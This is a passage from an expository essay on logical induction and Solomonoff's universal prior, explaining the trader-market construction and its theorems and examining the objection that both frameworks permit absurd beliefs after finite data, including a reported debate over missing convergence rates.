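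Neither theorem concerns what a reasoner should believe while it waits for a proof. According to a conjecture in the post, natural approximations of the modified prior fail even on an easy version of this problem, in which the reasoner has time to compute every earlier term of a sequence before guessing the next one. The procedure discards programs that make false assertions but gives no extra weight to those that make true ones, so a program does best by asserting very little. The original prior fails Hahn's test of learning from frequencies.

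### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* models those intermediate beliefs as prices in an imaginary stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who assigns the sentence a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. The reasoner publishes a new list of prices each day, and a computer must be able to calculate the whole sequence of lists.

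Meanwhile, a deductive process publishes proved sentences. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets, each containing the one before. For example, the set for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to get its prices right well before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The quantities traded must vary continuously with the prices, and a program must be able to write down the strategy for day n in time bounded by a polynomial in n.

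Without continuity, some markets would have no stable prices. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

*Logical Induction* values a trader's cash and shares on day n in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, respects "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything proved by day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

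Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then, and from that day on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and the trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5, and once "A or B" is proved, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

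### How the algorithm prevents exploitation

To defeat infinitely many traders, the algorithm merges them into one. A program can list all the polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and treating a program that misses its limit as making no trade. The algorithm gives each trader a range of budgets and scales down its trades so that a trader with a budget of b dollars can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It then adds the trades together, giving the kth trader with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b), to form a single trader that *Logical Induction* calls the trading firm.

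Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can't make money. Any proposed list of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lowering the price of each sentence it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed, so some list of prices stays the same under the adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain over all days below $1.

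The firm holds a fixed fraction of each trader's portfolio, so if any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. This closely resembles the argument that a mixture dominates its components, and the guarantee again depends on a constant. In the proof, the firm is worth at least 2^−(k+b) times as much as the kth trader with budget b, minus $2. The trader can therefore never make more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. In a market where no share is worth more than $1, this limit is about $6.3 million for the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of $1.

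### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the main theorems all describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property in question. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. The limiting prices must also satisfy the rules of probability. If a provable sentence settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make about 5 cents a share every day. If A and B can't both be true, but the price of "A or B" differed in the limit from the sum of their prices, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the other. The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions of the axioms, with theorems at probability 1 and refutable sentences at 0. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that Demski's algorithm has this property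 too, and that the main attraction of logical inductors is how early their beliefs become reasonable.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, running the program on input n would still give a proof that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 there, although the run might take longer than the age of the universe. The nth of these claims is easy to write down, and the theorem on timely learning implies that its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however much later the proof appears. If the prices kept dipping below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make more than a cent. *Logical Induction* compares this kind of learning to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

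When the truth follows no pattern that a fast program can detect, a logical inductor learns frequencies instead. Let the nth claim be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. Suppose that 10% of these claims are true, and that no polynomial-time strategy, even one that watches the prices, can select an infinite subset with a different rate. Then the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents. If it kept falling below 9 cents, a trader could buy on those days and gain more than a cent per share on average, because a tenth of the shares would eventually pay $1. This is close to what Hahn asked for, except that it concerns infinite sequences instead of one fixed collection of sentences.

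"Timely" here means only that the errors on day n shrink to 0 as n grows, which can take extremely long. *Logical Induction* proves that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence and every threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day by which the sentence's price has risen above that threshold for good. A computer with such a function could decide whether any given sentence was provable, which is impossible for a theory as strong as arithmetic. It would search for a proof while checking whether the price was below any threshold on or after the day given for it.

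The non-dogmatism theorem shows that if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price never converges to $0 or $1. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on such a sentence when its price falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, buying at least one share each time. If the price went to $0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1, and because the axioms don't refute the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share pays. A stronger version covers infinite sets of axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with the starting theory, the limiting probability that the first n of them are all true stays above some fixed ε > 0 for every n.

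Dominance over M has a similar proof. As in the modified Demski prior, the data bits correspond to symbols that the axioms don't mention, and P∞(x) is the limiting price of the sentence that describes the string x. The theorem is that P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for some constant C > 0 and every finite string x. The proof uses a series of traders, each spending at most $1. For example, the ninth buys the sentence for x whenever its price is below a twentieth of the current estimate of M(x). Since M is lower semicomputable, the estimates never exceed the true value, so every dollar spent buys shares whose average payout, weighted by M, is at least $20.

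If P∞ didn't dominate M, the ninth trader would find enough bargains to bring its average payout to $10. Its payout would then be at least $10 on at least one possible sequence of data, so it could gain $9 at a risk of $1. The same holds for every trader in the series, with ever larger possible gains, and a suitable combination of them would exploit the market. The dominance is also strict because, by the stronger form of non-dogmatism, P∞ gives positive probability to some sets that have probability 0 under M, such as the set of complete consistent extensions of arithmetic.

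The traders in the proofs of non-dogmatism and dominance never collect their winnings, because the deductive process never decides the sentences they bet on. Their gains exist only in worlds that nobody can rule out. Someone who thinks that a reasoner should fear only losses it might actually incur can accept the argument about "1 + 1 = 2" and still reject these two proofs. The regret argument for M avoids this weakness because a predictor of bits suffers its losses as the bits come in.

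### Why conditioning the universal prior doesn't work

Conditioning M on one more axiom of arithmetic each day is simpler but is no substitute. M gives probability 0 to the complete consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, so the joint probability of the axioms falls to 0.

Each conditional probability is then a ratio of two numbers that shrink towards 0, and M's dominance doesn't control that ratio. M's total log loss on the first n axioms is minus the logarithm of their joint probability, so it grows without limit. However many axioms M has been conditioned on, the total loss on the rest is still infinite, and nothing guarantees that M will ever assign a high probability to the next one.

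A logical inductor over a weaker theory avoids this. Its joint probability for the axioms has a positive limit, so its probability for each new axiom given the earlier ones must tend to 1, just as M's probability that a run of 1s will continue does. *Logical Induction* also proves that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. One could therefore start with only the axioms of logic, condition on more of Peano arithmetic each day, and keep every guarantee.

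### One criterion and many properties

Proponents see the number of these theorems as evidence for the criterion. *Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. Dominance over M is the eighth. Garrabrant and colleagues built only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, into the design of logical inductors and proved that ten more follow. The algorithm lacks three of the other five, including efficiency and the Gaifman condition, and *Logical Induction* leaves open whether it has the remaining two.

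Garrabrant and colleagues compare the logical induction criterion with the Dutch book argument for ordinary probability theory, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If someone's betting odds violate the probability axioms, a bookmaker can sell that person a Dutch book, so a ban on sure losses yields all the axioms. In mathematics this ban is too strict. A bookmaker who has computed the 87,653rd digit of π can win for certain against anyone who hasn't, and nobody could avoid this without knowing every logical truth. The logical induction criterion relaxes the ban by considering only bookmakers whose strategies a polynomial-time program can produce. An outside summary, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), calls it a weak "no Dutch book" condition. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the criterion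 captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" under computational limits.

The analogy is good, but it has an important gap. The classical argument applies to the odds a person offers today. The logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited gains over an infinite future, so a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days.

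Dominance also plays a smaller role in logical induction than in sequence prediction. In sequence prediction, it is equivalent to bounded regret, so the main argument for Solomonoff's prior rests on it. In logical induction, it is one consequence among many and doesn't by itself imply the others. The modified Demski prior also dominates M, but if the conjecture about its approximations is right, a reasoner who used those approximations could fail to learn patterns that a logical inductor would learn.

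## The objection that dominance allows any belief after finite data

The regret bound limits how much a universal prior can lose, but not when the losses occur. So a universal prior can satisfy all the theorems about total loss and convergence and still give absurd predictions after a thousand or even a trillion observations.

### A universal prior that bets against the run

Let X be any universal prior. Let V be the measure that gives probability 1 to a single sequence, a thousand 1s followed by 0s for ever, and let e be one in a million. Now mix the two:

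Y(x) = (1 − e) · V(x) + e · X(x).

Y is a semimeasure because it is a weighted average of two semimeasures. A program can approximate it from below because V is computable and X is lower semicomputable. Y also dominates everything that X dominates. If X(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every x, then Y(x) ≥ e · X(x) ≥ e · c · Q(x), so the constant is at worst a million times smaller. Y is therefore a universal prior.

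Suppose a reasoner with this prior sees a thousand 1s. The probability that the next bit is 0 is Y(1¹⁰⁰⁰0)/Y(1¹⁰⁰⁰), where 1¹⁰⁰⁰ is the string of a thousand 1s. The numerator is at least 1 − e, because V gives 1¹⁰⁰⁰0 probability 1, and the denominator is at most 1. So the reasoner assigns a probability of at least 0.999999 to the next bit being 0, however sensible X is.

If the 1s continue forever, the mistake adds little to Y's total loss. Suppose X loses 10 bits over the first 1,001 steps. Y loses less than two millionths of a bit over the first thousand, then gives the next 1 a probability of about one in a billion and loses 29.9 bits on that step. V gave probability 0 to that 1, so it drops out of the mixture, and from then on Y makes the same predictions as X. Y's total loss never exceeds X's by more than log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

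The same trick works on Solomonoff's own construction, which starts from a machine. Given a universal machine U, one can build another that reads its input until it finds a 1 or has read twenty 0s. If it finds a 1, it prints a thousand 1s and then 0s forever. If it reads twenty 0s, it runs the rest of the input on U. The new machine is universal because it can run any program for U with twenty 0s added to the front. Its Solomonoff prior is the mixture above with e = 2^−20, slightly less than one in a million. On this machine, a one-bit program prints the sequence that switches to 0s, while every program for "every bit is 1" has more than 20 bits, so a preference for short programs makes the prediction worse.

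Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after Goodman's "grue". In Python, printing 0s forever takes a shorter program than printing ten 0s and then 1s forever, but a language that treats different operations as basic could make the second program shorter. Neth concludes that using a Solomonoff prior doesn't by itself guarantee a high probability for another 0 after a long run of 0s.

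Y fails two of the five tests of sensible belief, because after a long unbroken regularity it assigns a probability near 1 to a break, and does so without any evidence for one. It still passes the test about true generalisations in the long run, because if the 1s do continue for ever, the probability it assigns to their doing so tends to 1.

### Any string and any next bit

Leike and Hutter state the general fact as a lemma in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Let q and q′ be rational numbers with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. If ξ is a universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights, and ρ is any lower semicomputable semimeasure, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture. The one-line proof is to multiply all of ξ's weights by q, then add q′ to the weight of ρ. The lemma covers environments that respond to an agent's actions, and sequence prediction is the special case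 without actions.

For any finite string x and any bit b, let ρ give probability 1 to the sequence that starts with x, continues with b and then has 0s forever. This ρ is computable because its program can contain a copy of x. With q = e and q′ = 1 − e, the mixture gives b a probability of at least 1 − e after x. So for any finite data, any next bit and any probability below 1, some universal prior gives that bit at least that probability after that data.

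This version gives a bad prediction on only one history. If the first bit isn't the one that ρ predicts, ρ drops out and does no further harm. A copying version affects every history. Let V assign the same probabilities as X to all strings of up to a thousand bits, and after that give probability 1 to an endless run of 0s. V is lower semicomputable because X is. For any string x of exactly a thousand bits,

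Y(x0)/Y(x) = [(1 − e) · X(x) + e · X(x0)]/X(x) ≥ 1 − e.

Whatever the first thousand bits are, the reasoner assigns a probability of at least 0.999999 to the next bit being 0. Y's predictions for the first thousand bits match X's exactly on every sequence, so no test on those bits could distinguish the two priors. If the next bit is 1, Y's loss on that step is exactly 19.9 bits greater than X's, and their predictions match from then on.

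Copying also weakens the reply that background knowledge makes the choice of machine unimportant. Suppose a reasoner places all of scientific knowledge, y, before the new data, as Rathmanner and Hutter suggest. If the reasoner's prior copies X for exactly the length of y, the reasoner will learn everything from y that someone using X would learn, and will then be nearly certain that the next symbol is 0. The reasoner can avoid this only by starting with a different prior.

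### How short is a short string?

Rathmanner and Hutter concede this for short strings, but argue that the choice of universal machine stops mattering as the string grows. Hutter's rough threshold is that predictions can be arbitrary for strings "shorter than typical compiler lengths", where a compiler is the prefix that makes one universal machine run another's programs.

For each universal machine, once a run of 1s passes a certain length, the probability of another 1 stays above 0.99. For the machine built above, that length is more than a thousand. The thousand can be replaced with 10^100 or any other number, so no single length works for every universal machine.

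The compiler threshold doesn't solve this problem. Let n be the length at which the odd machine switches to 0s. The compiler that lets the odd machine run U's programs is twenty 0s, whatever n is. The compiler in the other direction must describe the odd machine, but only the part that computes n depends on n. Since a short program can compute 10^100, this compiler might be only a few hundred bits long even when the string of 1s has 10^100 bits.

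A weaker version of the threshold does hold. If the two compilers have lengths a and b, the two priors' probabilities for a 0 after n 1s differ by a factor of at most 2^(a+b). U's prior gives that 0 a probability of about 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for n. So the other prior can make the 0 nearly certain only if the compilers' combined length is at least K(n) bits, up to a constant.

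This helps the defenders, because it means a machine only k bits away from a sensible one can go badly wrong on runs of 1s of only finitely many lengths. However, the largest number with a program of at most k bits grows faster than any computable function of k, so even someone who knew k would have no general method for computing how long a run must be to be safe.

### Choosing the machine first or the string first

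Sterkenburg's objection to agreement up to a constant depends on whether we choose the machines or the data first. Suppose we fix two machines before collecting data, and the compilers between them are 20 and 300 bits long. The total losses of the two machines' priors then differ by at most 300 bits on any string. After a million bits of data, that is an average of at most 0.0003 bits per prediction.

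If we fix the string first and then consider every pair of machines, the ratio between the two probabilities has no limit. For example, take a thousand 1s followed by a 0. A universal machine that prints this string on all but 2^−m of its random inputs gives the string a probability of at least 1 − 2^−m. Another that prints only 0s on the same share of its inputs gives the string a probability of at most 2^−m. The first probability is at least about a million times the second if m is 20, and about 10^301 times if m is 1,000.

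The objection doesn't require anyone to choose a machine after seeing the data, which no honest reasoner would do. Someone could have fixed the odd machine before the first observation, and the bad prediction would still follow if the data happened to be a thousand 1s. The bound for two fixed machines would hold throughout, but it compares their total losses, and the reasoner wants to know what to believe about the next bit, given the one string it has.

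Other families of priors restrict such beliefs more tightly. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed predictors that, after k 1s in n bits, give another 1 the probability (k + λ/2)/(n + λ), where a larger λ makes the predictor slower to learn. Laplace's rule is the case λ = 2. After a thousand 1s, λ = 2,000,000 gives another 1 a probability of about 0.50025, and no positive λ gives less than one half, even if we choose λ after seeing the string. Carnap's predictors miss most computable patterns, but they rule out the belief that a 0 is more likely than a 1 after a thousand 1s, which dominance allows.

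Any two of Carnap's predictors also converge to the same predictions on every sequence, because the data eventually outweigh λ. Universal priors don't have this property. Sterkenburg (2018) proves in *Universal Prediction* that for every universal machine, there is another machine and a sequence on which the two priors' predictions never converge. His 2026 chapter states a stronger result, for every pair of universal predictors, but the 2018 proof establishes only the weaker one. The weaker result still refutes the claim that differences between machines always disappear in the limit, and Sterkenburg uses it to correct a similar claim he made in 2016.

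The proof also mixes a universal prior with a semimeasure ν from *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007). That paper constructs a sequence that passes every computable test for fair coin tosses, along with ν, which is tailored to the sequence. Whenever the next two bits of the sequence are 01, ν gives the 0 probability 1, and it gives the sequence so far at least a quarter of the probability that a fair coin does.

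A universal prior can outperform the coin by at most a constant factor on such a sequence, so ν still has at least a fixed share of the mixture's weight at those moments. The mixture's probability for the 0 therefore exceeds the original prior's by at least a fixed amount. Because the pair 01 recurs forever, the two priors' predictions never converge.

This failure in the limit matters less than the failure after finite data, because a fair coin would produce such a sequence with probability 0. Neth notes that Bayesian convergence theorems generally allow exceptions of this kind. But the odd prediction after a thousand 1s occurs on one of the simplest possible sequences.

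### Recovery and repeated mistakes

Defenders can reply that the bad prior recovers as soon as a single 1 appears, because that removes V from the mixture and makes every later prediction as good as X's. On this view, the reasoner has made one mistake, which added 19.9 bits to its loss, and its total loss is still guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of any computable predictor's.

Hutter gives a milder defence of how Solomonoff's prior raises the probability of a break after a simple number of observations. He points out that people expected software failures on 1 January 2000, and treats the higher probability as a reason for extra caution on such dates, not for expecting a break. That is reasonable when the probability of a break stays small. But the theorem he relies on fixes the probability of a 0 after n 1s only up to a constant factor. It also holds for Y, with a constant large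 enough to allow near-certainty of a 0 after a thousand 1s.

A prior can also make the same mistake many times. For example, a mixture can include fifty measures, V₁ to V₅₀, where V₁ gives probability 1 to a run of 1s that ends after 1,000 bits, V₂ to one that ends after 2,000, and so on up to 50,000. V₁ gets a weight of 0.999999, and each later measure gets the same fraction of the weight that remains. This leaves X a weight of 10^−300, which is enough to make the mixture universal.

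If every bit is a 1, the reasoner is nearly certain after 1,000 bits that the next bit will be a 0, and is wrong. This rules out V₁, but V₂ now has 0.999999 of the remaining weight, so the reasoner makes the same mistake after 2,000 bits and every 1,000 bits after that. The first fifty mistakes together add about 997 bits to X's loss. If X loses 10 bits on this sequence, the mixture loses about 1,007 over the first 50,001 steps, while a fair coin loses 50,001, so the prior looks excellent when judged by total loss.

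Less confident false alarms are cheaper, so the same budget buys more of them.

| Probability given to the 0 at each false alarm | Extra loss per alarm, in bits | Alarms within a budget of 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 301 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 | 150 |
| 0.999999 | 19.9 | 50 |

These dates can also be consecutive. With 1,000 bits, a universal prior can assign a probability of at least one half to a 0 at each of the first thousand steps of an unbroken run of 1s. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that the usual error bound has the same weakness, because it doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors if a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits.

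Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a reasoner who has lost count of its observations would average over the possible counts. This helps against an isolated false alarm. If the reasoner thinks every count from 951 to 1,050 is equally likely, a single alarm at 1,000 gives the next 0 an average probability of only about 1%, plus whatever X contributes. But a prior with an alarm at every count in that range would still give the 0 a probability of at least 0.999999, with about 1,993 bits of extra loss.

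The trick can't keep the probability of a 0 high forever, because on an endless run of 1s the probabilities that a universal prior gives to a 0 have a finite sum. But the prior can still raise the probability of a 0 at infinitely many dates. For example, it could give a 0 a probability of at least 1/4 at the first of these dates, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, which would add one bit of loss in total.

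The recovery reply is therefore correct about the total loss, but it doesn't show that the reasoner's present belief is sensible. After each mistake, the prior predicts sensibly again only until the next date, and the dates can be as far apart as we like. The first could come after a thousand observations, the second after a million and the third after a trillion. Neth grants for the sake of argument that convergence gives Solomonoff's method some objectivity, but observes that convergence still gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after we have seen a finite number of green ones.

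A reasoner that knew its prior gave every run of 1s a probability of at least 2^−30 could conclude that an endless run would produce at most one false alarm at the 0.999999 level. But dominance guarantees only that some positive lower bound exists, without giving its value.

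## The same objection to logical inductors

Giving a universal prior an absurd belief requires a mixture built for the purpose. Giving a logical inductor one is easier, because its prices can be overwritten directly. *Logical Induction* proves that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Its example is a market that prices every sentence at 0 on day 23. This market still meets the logical induction criterion, even though on that day it assigns probability 0 to both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation.

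The proof turns a trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits the other. Suppose the markets differ only before day 100, and some trader exploits the first. A second trader can follow the same strategy in the second market, except that whenever the strategy needs a price from before day 100, it uses the first market's price, which is stored as a constant in its program. From day 100 on, the two traders buy and sell the same shares at the same prices, so their fortunes differ only by a fixed number of dollars from the first 99 days. Since the first trader has limited losses and unlimited gains, the second does too.

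The criterion allows a single day of absurd prices because it forbids only unlimited gains. A trader who gets a million free shares of provable sentences on day 23 makes a million dollars, which is a finite amount. If prices fell to zero on every day whose number is a power of ten, a trader could take a free share of "1 + 1 = 2" each time and gain without limit, so the market would fail the criterion.

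The same is true of any date, not just day 23. For any program that prints prices for every day up to, say, day 10^100, some logical inductor has exactly those prices. All the theorems that follow from the criterion hold for this inductor too, so none of them can restrict the prices on any given day. For example, consider the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The price on day n of the claim about input n must approach $1 as n grows, but the price on day one trillion of the claim about input one trillion can still be $0, and so can the prices of claims that were proved long before.

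A universal prior can't behave this badly. After a thousand 1s, it can give another 1 a probability of one in a billion, but it can't give it 0, and it can't give a string less probability than the string's two extensions have together. A logical inductor can break both rules on any finite set of days. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that logical inductors violate Cromwell's rule, the statistician Lindley's name for the advice to use probabilities of 0 and 1 only for what logic settles. It argues that a logical inductor may be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but always corrects such errors. That is true, but the theorem behind it concerns the limiting price and gives no bound on when the correction happens.

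### Why averaging doesn't work

The mixture trick for universal priors doesn't work for markets as it stands. Suppose a market charges the average of a logical inductor's price and a permanent price of 0. The price of every provable sentence then approaches 50 cents, so a trader can keep buying proved sentences at half their value. This happens because a fixed average never reduces the weight of a bad component, whereas in a Bayesian mixture the component loses its weight once the data refute it.

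*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers a question from Sam Eisenstat by showing that the average of two logical inductors can fail to be a logical inductor. The counterexample starts with any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, then builds a second one that slower traders also can't exploit, including those with enough time to compute the first one's prices. The two markets price sentences of the form "the first market prices this sentence below 50 cents today" differently. The first market's price for such a sentence has to approach 50 cents. The second market can take the first one's price into account, so its own price approaches $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false. The average is therefore close to 75 cents when the sentence is true and 25 cents when it is false. A trader who buys when the average is near 75 cents and sells when it is near 25 cents gains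 about 25 cents each time.

### Almost any limiting price for an undecided sentence

Overwriting the prices on finitely many days doesn't change their limits. Those limits are $1 for provable sentences and $0 for refutable ones, but the criterion allows almost any limit for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Defending the criterion on the grounds that only the limit matters therefore doesn't fully answer the objection.

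The theorem that establishes this is about universal inductors, which are logical inductors for sequences of bits. Each day a universal inductor has a computable probability distribution over infinite sequences. Its deductive process outputs nothing, so it receives no bits, but its distributions still converge. For any measure on infinite sequences, any finite list of continuous quantities and any margin of error, there is a universal inductor whose limiting distribution gives each quantity an expected value within that margin of its expected value under the measure.

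A quantity is continuous if finitely many bits determine it to any desired accuracy. The share of 1s in the first million bits is continuous, but whether every bit is a 1 is not continuous, because no finite run of 1s rules out a later 0. The theorem extends to logical inductors over theories such as Peano arithmetic, where truth values of sentences take the place of bits.

The proof modifies the usual algorithm by adding one trader, called Vice, that keeps chosen events at chosen prices. In a simple version, Vice has a target price p for one undecided sentence G. On a day when G costs x dollars, Vice buys p − x shares if the price is below the target, or sells x − p shares if it is above. The algorithm adds Vice's trades, at full size and with no budget limit, to the trading firm's. It then searches, as before, for prices at which the firm and Vice together gain almost nothing.

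Vice may lose money in this role, and if its losses had no limit, other traders could grow rich at its expense and exploit the market. A short calculation rules this out. On each day Vice gains (p − x)(1 − x) if G is true and −(p − x)x if G is false. Weight the first amount by p and the second by 1 − p, and the sum is (p − x)², which is never negative. Let T be Vice's total gain so far if G is true, and F its total gain if G is false. Then

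p · T + (1 − p) · F = the sum of (p − x)² over all days so far.

The firm can't lose more than $2, and the firm and Vice together can't gain more than $1, so neither T nor F can exceed $3. The left side is therefore at most 3, which means the sum of squared gaps on the right is also at most 3, however long the market runs. So the price of G must converge to p, and it can be 10 cents or more away from p on at most 300 days.

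The same equation limits Vice's losses. Since the left side is never negative and F is at most 3, T is at least −3(1 − p)/p. If p is 0.01, Vice can lose at most $297 when G is true, and by a similar argument at most about 3 cents when G is false. This also limits the firm's gains, so no trader in it can exploit the market, and the result is a logical inductor.

Vice loosens the limit on how much traders can make. Without it, the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can make at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from the day it joins the firm. With Vice holding G at one cent, that cap becomes 300 × 2^(k+b). In general, Vice multiplies the cap by 1/p for any target p below one half. A mixture that forces a universal prior into a bad prediction similarly weakens the dominance guarantee, because it multiplies the dominance constant by a small number. The logical inductor and the universal prior both still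 satisfy their definitions.

For example, let G be the claim that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Peano arithmetic can't prove G, and because G is true, it can't refute G either. With p = 0.01, the price of G tends to one cent. This market is still a logical inductor, so the reasoner comes to expect each instance to hold, but remains 99% confident that some instance fails. With p = 0.99, the reasoner has the same evidence and the same guarantees, but is 99% confident of G.

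Some doubt about G is unavoidable because its denial is consistent with the axioms. They have interpretations containing extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the program may go wrong at one of those. A logical inductor's price for G therefore can't converge to $1. But nothing in the axioms or the checked instances favours 1% over 99%, and a logical inductor that settles at 1% fails the third test of sensible belief, which requires growing confidence in a true generalisation. It also doesn't recover as it does from a bad day 23, because no proof or refutation of G ever arrives. M does better with generalisations about data from a computable source, since its confidence in a true one tends to 1 on every universal machine.

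### What no logical inductor can believe

This freedom has limits. *Logical Induction* proves that for each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that the limiting price of any undecided sentence is at least C · 2^(−κ) away from both 0 and 1, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This excludes very little for a single sentence, because C varies between inductors and can be tiny. It excludes more for an infinite list of undecided sentences that a program can generate. Printing the nth sentence takes a program of only about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant, so the limiting prices along the list can shrink towards 0, but not as fast as 2^(−n).

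A second theorem shows that a universal inductor can't approach some measures if closeness has to hold for all events at once. A sequence is limit-computable if some program can guess each bit and revise its guess finitely many times before settling on the right answer, even if it never signals that it has settled. If a measure gives probability 1 to a sequence that is not limit-computable, the limit of every universal inductor gives that sequence probability 0.

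To see why, suppose some limit gave the sequence a positive probability. After a long enough opening string, the sequence would have more than half of the remaining probability, so the limiting prices would favour each later bit. The market's program computes daily prices that converge to those limits, so guesses based on the daily prices would eventually settle on the right bits. The sequence would therefore be limit-computable after all.

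The list of all truths of arithmetic is a sequence of this kind, and no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives the complete list a positive probability in the limit. Yet by the density theorem, some logical inductor's limiting prices for the first million undecided sentences are all within a tenth of a cent of the truth, and another's are all that close to some other consistent set of answers. A restriction on infinite lists therefore gives little protection against bad answers to particular questions.

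It is also unclear how much two logical inductors can differ overall. Any two universal priors dominate each other. Garrabrant asked in 2016 whether the same is true of the limits of any two universal inductors, and left the question open.

### The dispute over missing rates

One critic raised this weakness in an online debate about logical induction, objecting that the ban on exploitation discards all information about rates. The ban requires a trader's gains to be finite but doesn't limit how long the market can take to stop offering them. Each theorem therefore guarantees only that some pattern will hold from some day on. That day can differ between patterns, and with infinitely many patterns there may be no day by which all of them hold.

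The algorithm adds the kth trader to the firm on day k, so only finitely many traders can influence the prices on any given day. If it stopped admitting new traders after day 10^100, the market would no longer meet the criterion, and the proofs of the theorems would fail. But the prices would stay the same through day 10^100, so nobody would live to see a difference. The critic concluded that the guarantee can't be what makes any price we could observe a good one.

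The critic compared this with two ways of finding a root of an equation. Newton's method, starting from a guess of 1.5, gives the square root of 2 correctly to eleven decimal places after three steps. Trying the rational numbers one by one in an arbitrary order and keeping the best so far also converges, because every rational number turns up eventually. But if the order begins with a trillion numbers above 1,000, the first trillion steps are useless. A proof of convergence doesn't distinguish the two methods, and the critic thought a proof that no trader exploits a market is no more informative.

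Another participant argued that better analysis can't fill this gap in general, because no computable function can give the day by which each price is close to its limit, even for provable sentences alone. The participant contrasted this with an algorithm whose running time grows as the twelfth power of the input's length, which is slow but encouraging because later work may speed it up. A slow method is less encouraging when a theorem already rules out the improvement one needs.

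*Logical Induction* acknowledges much of this. It calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical", mentions its poor convergence bounds and leaves the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence to later work.

*A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) had extended the theory from sentences to a much wider range of possibilities, including sequences of real numbers. Vanessa Kosoy, who was more interested in forecasting than in logic, first replied to the critic that no learning method converges at the same speed for every pattern. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a trillion steps, no reasoner can tell them apart sooner. The speed of Bayesian learning also varies, since it depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

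That is a good answer to anyone who demands one date for all patterns, but it doesn't fully meet the complaint. Someone who knows a Bayesian's prior weights can often work out roughly how much evidence a hypothesis needs. In the mixture that gives "every bit is 1" a weight of 2^−2000, that hypothesis needs about 2,000 bits. Someone who knows only that a market is a logical inductor has no such weights to work from.

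Kosoy's second reply was that the construction supplies some, because it caps each trader's gains. In Kosoy's version, a trader whose losses stay below a given budget can never gain more than a constant divided by the weight the firm gives to that trader and budget, or the amount the trader gained before joining the firm, whichever is larger. Kosoy compared this cap to the bounds on total mistakes that are standard in online learning, the study of predictors that learn from one observation at a time.

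The cap limits how many profitable bets a trader can complete, but not how long each bet takes. Consider a trader that buys one share of an instance of the slow program's pattern whenever the price is below 90 cents, then waits for the proof before buying again. It never risks as much as $1, and each completed purchase gains at least 10 cents. If it is the twentieth trader on the list, its profit is capped at about $6.3 million, so it can complete at most about 63 million purchases. But a proof may take longer than the age of the universe, and while the trader waits, the market can go on underpricing other instances for any number of days.

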